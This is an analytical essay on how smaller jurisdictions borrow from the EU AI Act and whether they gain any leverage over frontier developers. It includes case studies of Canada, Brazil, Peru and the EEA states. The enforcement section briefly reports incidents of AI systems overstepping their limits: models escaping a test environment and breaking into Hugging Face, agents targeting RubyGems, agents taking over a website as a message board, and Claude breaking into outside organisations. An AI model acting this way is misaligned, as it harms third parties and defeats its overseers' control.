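# How smaller jurisdictions shape or merely follow frontier AI rules

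## How rules spread between countries, and what counts as leverage

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies train them. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Most other governments therefore regulate products that foreign companies build abroad. Many have still passed or drafted laws, often borrowing definitions and duties from larger jurisdictions, especially from the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

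A government can have reasons to legislate on AI even if no developer is based in its jurisdiction. Its residents use the models, its employers and hospitals build them into their work, and the government itself is often a buyer. Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that states are the main customers for many large AI applications, and that companies cannot by themselves give the public enough reason to trust their products, so regulation partly creates the market it governs. But none of this gives a government leverage, which is the ability to get a developer to do something it would not otherwise do.

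### Four ways a policy travels

Political scientists speak of policy diffusion when one government's choice depends on the earlier choices of others. Two governments with the same problem may also reach the same answer independently, and anyone who claims diffusion has to rule that out first. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat independent choice as the null hypothesis in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of market and democratic reforms. They distinguish coercion, competition, learning and emulation as mechanisms of diffusion.

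Coercion means that a stronger party changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose. The usual example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which attaches policy conditions to its loans. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that this party wanted the policy, and trace how the pressure reached the adopting countries, for instance by showing that they depended heavily on IMF money. Even then the label can mislead, because some governments take the loans because they want the conditions imposed on them. Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer version, in which large economies agree on a standard and smaller ones have little choice but to join.

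Competition spreads rules between countries of similar standing. For example, developing countries were much more likely to sign a bilateral investment treaty when their closest rivals for trade and investment had already done so. These treaties give foreign investors better legal redress in countries whose courts they may not trust.

Learning happens when officials see evidence of how a policy worked elsewhere and revise their beliefs about it, though their new beliefs may be wrong. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, governments gave a lot of weight to evidence that downsizing helped the economy and very little to evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth.

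Emulation occurs when a government adopts a rule because respected states or experts treat it as proper to have. For example, many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. The others had accepted a norm they could not afford to carry out.

Learning and imitation are hard to tell apart because both produce a copied rule. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, explain the difference with the example of a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burnt, and so learns from the act, while another jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, and so imitates the person. They tested the distinction on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city already had the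 rule, and learning by the share of the state's population that such rules already covered. A city whose larger neighbour had adopted a restriction was three times as likely to adopt the same one in a given year. The estimated effect of imitation fell by more than half once they controlled for the other mechanisms, so much of the apparent imitation was probably learning from many cities at once. The remaining imitation effect was also shorter-lived, falling by nearly half with a two-year lag, while the learning effect fell by less than a quarter.

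Their measure of learning is indirect because it records opportunities to learn, not whether officials read evaluations. Cities inside one federation are also an imperfect proxy for countries. Still, their results for small cities are relevant to smaller jurisdictions. Small cities learned less from others, imitated more, and worried more about losing business to neighbours, which is consistent with their having fewer staff to study what a policy did. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons similarly found strong support for competition and emulation among countries, and judged that textbook rational learning requires more information than governments have.

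There is even less information about AI rules. In August 2025, Crum considered it too early to say whether the AI Act was setting a worldwide standard, because many of the instruments needed to apply it were still being developed. A government that borrowed from the Act before then could rely on its text and reputation, but had little evidence of its results.

### The Brussels effect and the experimentalist alternative

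EU rules can also reach other countries through companies, even if no foreign government adopts them. Anu Bradford named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In the *de facto* Brussels effect, a company changes its product or conduct to keep access to the EU market, then finds it cheaper to apply the same standard everywhere. In the *de jure* effect, other states write EU-style rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because exporters that already meet the EU standard have an incentive to lobby for it at home so that their domestic competitors must meet it too.

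Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this kind of reach.

- **Market size.** Access to the jurisdiction's consumers must be worth more to the company than the cost of adjusting. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, but Korean and Japanese makers with a strong European business adapted.
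- **Regulatory capacity.** The jurisdiction needs expert staff and the power to impose real costs, including exclusion from the market.
- **A preference for strict rules.** A company that obeys the strictest rule usually satisfies the laxer ones without trying, so only the strictest spreads.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule must bear on something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to another financial centre.
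- **Non-divisibility.** The company must find it impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards for different markets.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) divided the last condition into three kinds of obstacle to treating markets separately. The obstacle can be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete country by country; technical, when engineers cannot easily separate a service by market; or economic, because of economies of scale. She argued that only the EU met all five conditions. Smaller states usually lack the market size and often the capacity. In her account, they copy EU law because it is detailed and available in many languages, so a government with a small civil service can in effect outsource the drafting to the better-equipped EU.

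Her theory implies that a smaller state gains little influence over companies by copying EU law. Where the de facto effect works, a company already follows the EU standard in every country, so the copied law changes nothing. The law could change the company's behavior where the company can keep a separate European version, but enforcing it would take a large market and a strong regulator, which the smaller state lacks.

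Loose use of the term "Brussels effect" blurs four meanings that Greenleaf separates in *EU AI Act*: EU law that expressly binds companies abroad, imitation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the entry of EU standards into international agreements. He attributes the spread of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, into foreign law to imitation by legislatures. A count of EU-style statutes therefore measures what legislatures do, so claims about companies' conduct need separate evidence.

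Opinions differ on how far this applies to AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the AI Act was still a proposal, tentatively forecast both effects for parts of it. Much of the paper's reasoning is based on what it calls early forking. If a rule affects a fundamental feature, a developer that wants a non-compliant version for other markets has to split the product early in development and maintain two versions in parallel, so it may prefer to sell the compliant version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected less of this where markets are regional, as in credit scoring.

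Crum doubts the parallel between the AI Act and the GDPR. Internet platforms are hard to divide by country because their value lies in one connected network. He argues that AI applications are more like plug-ins, which users can swap and suppliers can adapt to each market. The AI Act is also largely procedural. It requires companies to assess, document and manage risks, but leaves much of the substance to future standards. Crum thinks experimentalist governance, a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, fits better. In their account, jurisdictions share broad goals but are unsure which instruments work, so each tries its own, monitors the others' results and borrows selectively. No central body sets the rules, and the EU revises its own in light of experience elsewhere.

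The two theories imply nearly opposite strategies for smaller jurisdictions. If the Brussels effect is strong, a small country does best to influence the EU text before it is final. Under experimentalism, it can try a new rule that others learn from, while copying an existing rule exactly contributes almost nothing because it tests nothing new.

The kind of duty probably matters more than the choice of theory. Crum's point about divisibility applies well to applications, where a company can add a label, an age check or a local complaints desk in one country alone. It applies less well to training a frontier model, which happens once, at great cost, for all markets. A duty to test that model before release, or to change how it is trained, is hard to confine to one country. Such duties would spread furthest if a small jurisdiction could impose them, but developers also have the most reason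 to resist them.

### How researchers detect copying

The simplest evidence of borrowing is shared wording. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) proposed an algorithm that finds similar sequences of text in bills from American state legislatures and uses the overlap to measure how similar the policies are. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so newer work also compares meaning. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which compares official advice to schools, counts the runs of five, eight and ten words that two documents share. It also counts pairs of sentences that a language model scores as close in meaning, with one threshold for close paraphrases and higher ones for near-duplicates and verbatim copies.

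These counts show that two documents overlap, but not which borrowed from the other or whether both drew on a third. One example of copying in the school guidance involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from the education initiative TeachAI. If two states use the same template, their guidance will be similar even if neither has read the other's text.

Countries can also end up with similar rules without borrowing from each other. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared the public lists in which governments record their own AI systems. They noted which of 23 possible fields each list had, such as the system's name, its legal basis or a route of appeal. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of lists, which is the number of fields both have divided by the number that at least one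 has. If one list has ten fields, another has eight, and six are common to both, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. The average across 120 pairs was 0.53.

That overlap may not come from copying, because every list names the system and the organisation responsible for it, and it is hard to imagine a list that would not. Das and Guha suggest that common administrative problems, widely circulating norms and a limited vocabulary for describing AI could also explain it. They also checked whether lists published closer together were more alike. Lists that appeared within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, against 0.504 for those further apart, a gap small enough to be chance. This does not rule out borrowing, because governments adapt what they take, and a shared idea can lead to quite different designs.

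They conclude that showing how a rule spread requires evidence of contact between the adopters: a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional networks, or drafters' own account of their decisions. Unusual similarities are also stronger evidence than common ones. Two AI laws might both define "provider" by coincidence, but coincidence is a much less likely explanation when a bill reproduces an unusual number or a category that makes sense only within another legal system.

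### Comply, ignore or leave

When a smaller jurisdiction passes a rule, whether copied or not, a company must decide how to respond. Bradford describes this decision as weighing the value of the market against the cost of adjusting to it. Her conditions already include a capable regulator, so the company can only comply or leave. Without a capable regulator, it could also carry on as before.

Each option has a price. A developer that leaves gives up its local profit, *B*. One that ignores the rule faces an expected penalty, which is the probability of enforcement, *q*, times the loss if enforcement comes, *F*. Complying costs whatever the developer must do beyond its existing practice, *C*, plus the cost of the precedent, *P*: other governments may see that the demand worked and make it too. The payoffs are then

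- comply: *B* − *C* − *P*
- ignore: *B* − *qF*
- leave: 0

which comes to the same as choosing the smallest of *C* + *P*, *qF* and *B*.

In an example with invented figures, a developer earns $40 million a year in a mid-sized country. The country passes a law requiring an outside body to test each new model before release, which no other jurisdiction demands. Testing costs $6 million a year. The developer thinks that if it complies, each of five other governments has a 50% chance of demanding a separate test at $4 million, so the expected cost of the precedent is 5 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $10 million. The maximum fine is $30 million, but the regulator is so short of staff that the chance of a fine is 10%. The expected cost is $16 million for complying and $3 million for ignoring the law, so the developer ignores it.

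Now suppose the country hires investigators and gives them power to block the service for a year. The chance of being caught rises to 25%, and a developer that is caught loses $70 million (the fine plus a year's profit). Ignoring the law then has an expected cost of $17.5 million, so the developer complies.

| Rule and enforcement ($ million a year, invented) | Comply (*C* + *P*) | Ignore (*qF*) | Leave (*B*) | Choice |
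|---|---|---|---|---|
| New testing duty, weak regulator | 6 + 10 = 16 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 40 | Ignore |
| New testing duty, stronger regulator that can block | 6 + 10 = 16 | 25% × 70 = 17.5 | 40 | Comply |
| Duty to change how the model is trained, near-certain enforcement | 60 + 10 = 70 | 80% × 70 = 56 | 40 | Leave |
| Copy of a duty the developer already meets elsewhere, weak regulator | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 40 | Comply |

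A jurisdiction can extract no more than the smaller of *qF* and *B*. Better enforcement raises this limit until it reaches the value of the market, beyond which the developer leaves. The third row shows why size matters so much for duties that affect training. The developer bears the full $60 million even if only one country makes the demand, and a market worth $1 billion a year could justify that expense, but one worth $40 million could not. Precedent also puts small jurisdictions at a disadvantage. In the first two rows it costs the developer more than the testing itself, so a developer may fight a modest demand from a small country for reasons that have little to do with that country.

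Developers do not usually publish their profit by country or how much they think a precedent matters, so outsiders cannot easily tell a serious threat to leave from a bluff. A developer can also leave partially, by delaying a release or withholding one feature. If it has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can hardly withdraw the model, because anyone can keep running a downloaded copy. For the same reason, the regulator has little to block. Compliance also sometimes earns a company at least as much as it costs. Bradford observes that companies may adopt high standards for their reputation, and Crum expects AI firms to want regulation that makes customers trust them. For such a company *C* may be negative, and it would have complied with a much weaker law.

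### The test of added effect

The last row of the table matters most for copied rules. The same understaffed regulator that got no compliance with its own testing duty gets full compliance with the copy, because the developer already does the work for another jurisdiction. Complying costs the developer only $200,000 for translation and filing, and sets no new precedent. A minister could truthfully report that every frontier developer obeys the law, but the law's added effect, meaning the change in a developer's conduct beyond what other jurisdictions' rules already required, would be one more set of documents.

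High compliance is poor evidence of leverage, because a developer may comply by doing what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe what it would have done without the rule, so the evidence has to be indirect. A change in the developer's conduct suggests leverage if it came after the local law and before any similar duty elsewhere, if it occurred only in that country, or if only that country's rule required it. A practice the developer had already announced worldwide is evidence against leverage. A rule can also change conduct in ways the legislature may not have wanted, for example by leading the developer to withdraw its service.

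The test works less well when rules overlap. If two jurisdictions require the same safety report, repealing either rule alone changes nothing, so on a strict reading neither has any added effect, even though together they are the reason the report exists. It is fairer to credit the earlier rule with the change in conduct and the later one only with whatever it adds.

A domestic copy of the EU's AI rules may add local enforcement, because it gives domestic regulators and courts a law to apply. The EU polices its own market, and a user in Lima or Seoul harmed by a model cannot expect Brussels to take up the case. Enforcing a copy can also take fewer resources. Bradford notes that countries with limited resources follow EU competition investigations with cases of their own, relying on the EU's findings. The same could happen with AI if the rules are close enough for the findings to carry over.

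A government that copies another jurisdiction's rule can also gain a right to information. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks, to document technical details, and the AI Office in the European Commission supervises them. Other governments have no claim to those documents, but they can create one by copying the duty into their own law. This adds little work for a developer that has already written the documents. How useful the documents are to a government depends on whether it employs anyone who can understand them.

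Finally, copying a rule may preserve the policy if the original is repealed. Shipan and Volden give the example of a city that passes a weaker smoking rule than its state's so that the policy continues if the state reverses itself. AI rules could also be repealed or delayed. Crum reported in 2025 that pressure from the US government and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation.

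The copied rule works as a backstop only if complying costs the developer less than the expected penalty. Suppose the copied duty in the table requires outside testing, and the larger jurisdiction repeals the original. The developer no longer does the work for anyone else, so the cost of complying with the copy rises from $0.2 million to the full $6 million. The expected penalty is still $3 million, so the developer stops testing. If most of the expense was in setting up the tests, and each further year cost only $2 million, the developer would continue unless it feared the precedent. Otherwise the country needs the stronger regulator in the second row, and needs it before the repeal, when every developer is complying and spending on investigators looks wasteful.

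## The EU AI Act and the bills modelled on it in Canada, Brazil and Peru

Countries that copy the AI Act usually have smaller markets and weaker regulators than the EU, so they are unlikely to get much more from developers than the EU has, except where their versions include additional duties.

### What the EU requires of model developers

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or medical care. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during negotiations, and it is the part that applies most directly to frontier developers.

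According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers based outside the EU generally must also appoint a representative inside it.

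Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), these providers must have risk management policies, evaluate their models, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of human control.

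OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published safety policies and tested their models for dangerous capabilities before these duties began in August 2025, so the evaluation duty overlaps heavily with what they already did. The Act is more likely to have changed their practice where it required something new, most plausibly the summary of training data and the incident reports.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

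The Act states model providers' duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet them. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced ones.

Companies that sign the GPAI Code of Practice can better predict what the European Commission will demand of them. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

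The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists more than 20 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral and Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer had signed.

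xAI signed the safety chapter, which had the heaviest technical demands, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it called "overreach". Most frontier developers already did safety testing, whereas disclosing training data could help their competitors and expose them to lawsuits from authors. The signatures alone are therefore weak evidence of EU leverage.

### Enforcement since August 2026

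For the first year, the Act's duties on model developers were binding, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. The AI Office relied instead on informal discussions with developers, which The EU AI Act Newsletter calls technical compliance dialogues. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only sketchy information for the required summary of their training data, and some had published none. Some of these omissions may have been lawful, since SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement for models already on the market starts only in 2027.

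The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets them out article by article. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine it for giving false or incomplete answers. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a formal dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

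Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented model theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. Its new powers therefore let it pursue the duty companies had complied with least.

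A series of incidents then tested the duty to report. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office and the public. It filed no formal report about a separate incident in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed that incident in September, and the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

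Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, but a Commission spokesman quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) said the Commission had received an incident report. Cornelißen points out that the spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay".

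The reporting duty has therefore had some effect, but the developer has a lot of room to decide which incidents count because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in fell under the duty but that future incidents may not. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly, so the duty's clearest added effect is that a regulator received a formal report and could ask follow-up questions.

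Those questions became more formal in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests, both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies.

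The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research and both break-ins happened during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over the break-ins, but people familiar with the planned investigations think they could still amount to a failure to assess risk properly. If the lawyers are right, a country that copied the Act with its research exemption would have no authority over such incidents either, however well it staffed its regulator.

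Staffing constrains even the EU. The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office can draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could require access to any model, so Anthropic's cooperation owes more to the company's willingness than to the Commission's new powers.

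By early December 2026, four months after gaining its powers under the AI Act, the EU had obtained documents, answers and at least one incident report, but it had not fined a frontier developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal procedure for reporting misbehaviour by its models faster. It was then under pressure from journalists, outside researchers and former employees as well as the EU, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change was due to the Act.

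### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, kept the start date for enforcing the rules on models but postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), requirements for systems in listed areas such as hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

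Supporters presented the package as relief from paperwork. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, regards it as deregulation and argues that it narrows what authorities can enforce and shifts responsibility away from developers. The high-risk category is the part of the Act that foreign legislators have mostly borrowed, so the delay means that any who copy it before the end of 2027 will be copying requirements that the EU has not yet applied to any company.

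### The 2022 forecast and the outcome

The delay is also relevant to a forecast that Siegmann and Anderljung published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They expected parts of the regime to produce both kinds of Brussels effect, and thought the de facto kind particularly likely among large American technology companies with systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The de facto prediction, that companies will sell their EU-compliant systems worldwide, remains untested because no company has yet had to bring a high-risk system into line with the Act. Some may have started preparing, but the postponement of that requirement gave them a reason to stop.

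The de jure prediction has come true only in a weak sense. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, while Peru had passed laws that echoed it. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) mentions that the US state of Colorado also passed an AI law, which US lawyers described as influenced by the EU's. The prediction holds for several jurisdictions if borrowing a category counts as adopting "parts" of the regime, but it fails if the test is a law that puts comparable duties on companies and has a regulator able to enforce them.

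General-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal hardly touched, are more likely to show a de facto effect. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about early forking implies that any change the EU forced on training would spread worldwide. But a developer can also separate markets by withholding a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new Llama models that could process images away from European users, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. When a company sells the same model everywhere and has signed the Code, the Code's effect is hard to isolate. A convincing case would need a safety measure that the Code required, that the company introduced after signing, and that its earlier policies lacked.

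*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the influence of regulation in the privacy policies of 11 developers from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The researchers collected 74 successive versions of these policies and 115 related documents, up to August 2025. A program compared each policy with the previous version, sentence by sentence, and found 3,463 changes, which two of the researchers classified by hand. The researchers then compared the timing of the changes with 18 events, such as model releases and investigations by data protection authorities.

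The GDPR had clearly influenced developers' language. Five of them, including DeepSeek in China, used its term "data controller". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act by name, in a supplementary document about responsibilities under AI laws. The study found no direct reference to the Act by any developer outside the EU.

This is weaker evidence against a Brussels effect than it first appears. The data end in the month when the model duties began, and developers would not normally describe safety tests or incident reports in a privacy policy. Tao and colleagues also noticed companies replacing the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so a law can shape a policy without being named in it. The study does show a contrast with the GDPR, which had been in force for years and had already led to action against individual developers. Some of the clearest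 changes to privacy policies followed such action. OpenAI, for example, expanded its explanations within a month of a temporary ban in Italy.

The same documents contain a precedent for countries that copy EU law. Brazil modelled its 2018 data protection law largely on the GDPR. Anthropic's privacy policy has a section for Brazilian users that explains the legal grounds for using their data, their rights and the safeguards for sending data abroad. Meta has separate AI terms for Brazil. Brazilians can rely on these changes to the documents in dealing with the companies, but nothing in the study suggests that Brazil's law altered how anyone built a model.

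### Canada's AI and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also rewrote the country's privacy law. The EU's Act was still a draft. Canada adopted its method of concentrating duties on riskier systems, but called these "high-impact" and left the definition to later regulations. In place of the EU's list of banned practices, the Canadian bill made it a crime to release a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred.

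Critics objected that Parliament could not judge a bill that left its main category undefined. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that moved the bill closer to the EU's. The amendments named classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems. A developer would have had to assess possible harms before release, reduce them, test whether its measures worked and describe the system's capabilities and limits in plain language.

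A frontier developer that complied with the EU's Act would have done most of this already. The main additions would have been filings in Ottawa and an official there who could demand records and order audits. On paper, the penalties were as large as the EU's. Breaking the main requirements carried a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater, and the most serious crimes carried up to 5% or C$25 million. In practice, a company stood to lose no more than the Canadian market was worth to it.

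The bill died without a final vote on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament's session ended. A few months later, his successor's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefit. Canada still had no AI law when its AI minister attended the 2026 AI summit in India, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complained. Cohere, Canada's leading developer, had meanwhile agreed to follow the EU's Code, which formally committed it to safety measures that no Canadian statute required.

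### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's bill follows the EU more closely. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. It bans systems of "excessive risk" and puts the strictest duties on high-risk ones, much as the EU's Act does. Almada observes that it also tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review.

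Brazil's Senate passed an amended AI bill in December 2024. Its section on general-purpose models with systemic risk would require a developer to document its tests and the remaining risks, and to publish a summary of the training data, before selling the model in Brazil. These requirements resemble what the EU already requires, so their added effect would be small.

Brazil's Senate went further than the EU on copyright. The EU requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining. The Senate voted to make developers pay rights holders for protected works used to train commercial systems, a substantial requirement that could give Brazil an effect of its own. Developers have strong reasons to fight it, since paying would set a precedent for authors in every other country. They could also argue that Brazilian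 copyright law does not apply to their training, which takes place mostly outside Brazil.

The bill's fines would give a developer little reason to accept such a precedent. They cannot exceed 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, or R$50 million (roughly $9 million), for each violation. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, including $300 million from Brazil, would face a maximum fine of $6 million there, compared with $600 million, or 3% of worldwide revenue, for violating the EU's model duties. The power to suspend a system is a stronger threat because it would put the developer's entire Brazilian business at risk, but it is doubtful that a regulator would cut off a service that millions of people use over payments to authors.

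CEPA reported that industry opposition had weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the Senate vote. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where a special committee held hearings in 2025, but the year ended without a vote.

### Peru's law

Of the three, only Peru has completed its legislation. Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023, before the EU had finished its Act. The short law promotes the use of AI, states principles such as risk-based security standards, and makes an office under the prime minister responsible for AI policy. The government added the detail in a decree of September 2025, which took effect in January 2026 and phases in its requirements by sector over several years.

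Like the EU AI Act, Peru's decree lists prohibited uses, and high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and health. It has no counterpart to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, so it affects a frontier developer mainly when the developer or a customer applies the model to a listed use in Peru. In many cases the burden will fall on a local bank, school or clinic, which may ask the developer for documents. The developer will usually have prepared similar ones for European customers.

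CEPA counted two AI laws and 17 bills in Peru, and reported analysts' warnings that the country lacked the oversight to make the rules effective. No frontier developer is known to have changed a model or a release because of the laws or bills. Peru's rules for high-risk AI are in force almost two years before the EU's, so Peruvian officials have to apply them without first seeing how the EU applies the original.

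### Why so few bills passed

One explanation is that the EU's Act is a poor model for other countries. CEPA cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who considers it too complex to copy easily because it combines product-safety audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. It also makes companies pay for assessments and paperwork before they can sell anything, which deters governments that hope to build an AI industry. The Act was passed before international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD had finished their own work on AI. Most governments that copied the GDPR already agreed that privacy needed protection, but many still expect AI to bring more benefits than risks.

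Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal experts to apply the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Even in the EU, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 members had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai.

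The alternative explanation is political. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that industry dominated the consultations on Bill C-27, that workers and civil society had no real part in them, and that the resulting controversy helped kill the bill. The think tank also points to pressure through trade policy. American technology lobby groups have filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators about digital rules in more than 40 countries, with Canada, Brazil and the EU among the main targets.

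Canada's bill died two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so pressure from his administration cannot have been the cause. It died because the parliamentary session ended, after disputes over the empty definition, the consultations and the accompanying privacy reform had kept it from a vote for two and a half years. American pressure more plausibly explains why the next government did not bring it back, though Solomon's preference for economic growth would explain that too.

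Brazil's Senate approved a text close to the EU's and even added to it, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the EU model itself is unsuitable. Industry managed to narrow the scope of the costly duties there. Peru adopted the EU's risk categories but few means of enforcing them. In both countries, the categories met less resistance than the obligations that would cost companies money. This fits an explanation based on who bears the costs better than one based on legal complexity, although three countries are too few to be sure.

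### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) without being EU members. When the EU passes a law that concerns the single market, a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement, and the three countries must then implement it at home. Their experts can comment while the Commission drafts a law, but they have no vote in the Council or the European Parliament. In principle, they can refuse a law, but they risk losing access to the related part of the market.

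The AI Act is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area (EEA), so Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are due to adopt all of it, including the chapter on general-purpose models. Norway was the first of the three to act. In June 2025 its government published a draft law to apply the Act and opened a three-month consultation, aiming to have the law in force by late summer 2026. The EEA Joint Committee had not yet added the Act to the EEA Agreement at that point. Until it does, the Act applies to Norwegian companies only as it does to other foreign companies whose products reach the EU, and the three countries have no obligation to enforce it at home.

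Adoption of the Act in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein is unlikely to change what frontier developers do. The three countries have about six million inhabitants, compared with some 450 million in the EU, and a developer that meets the Act's requirements for the EU has nothing more to build for them. Their residents will gain a domestic authority that can act on complaints about high-risk systems and prohibited uses.

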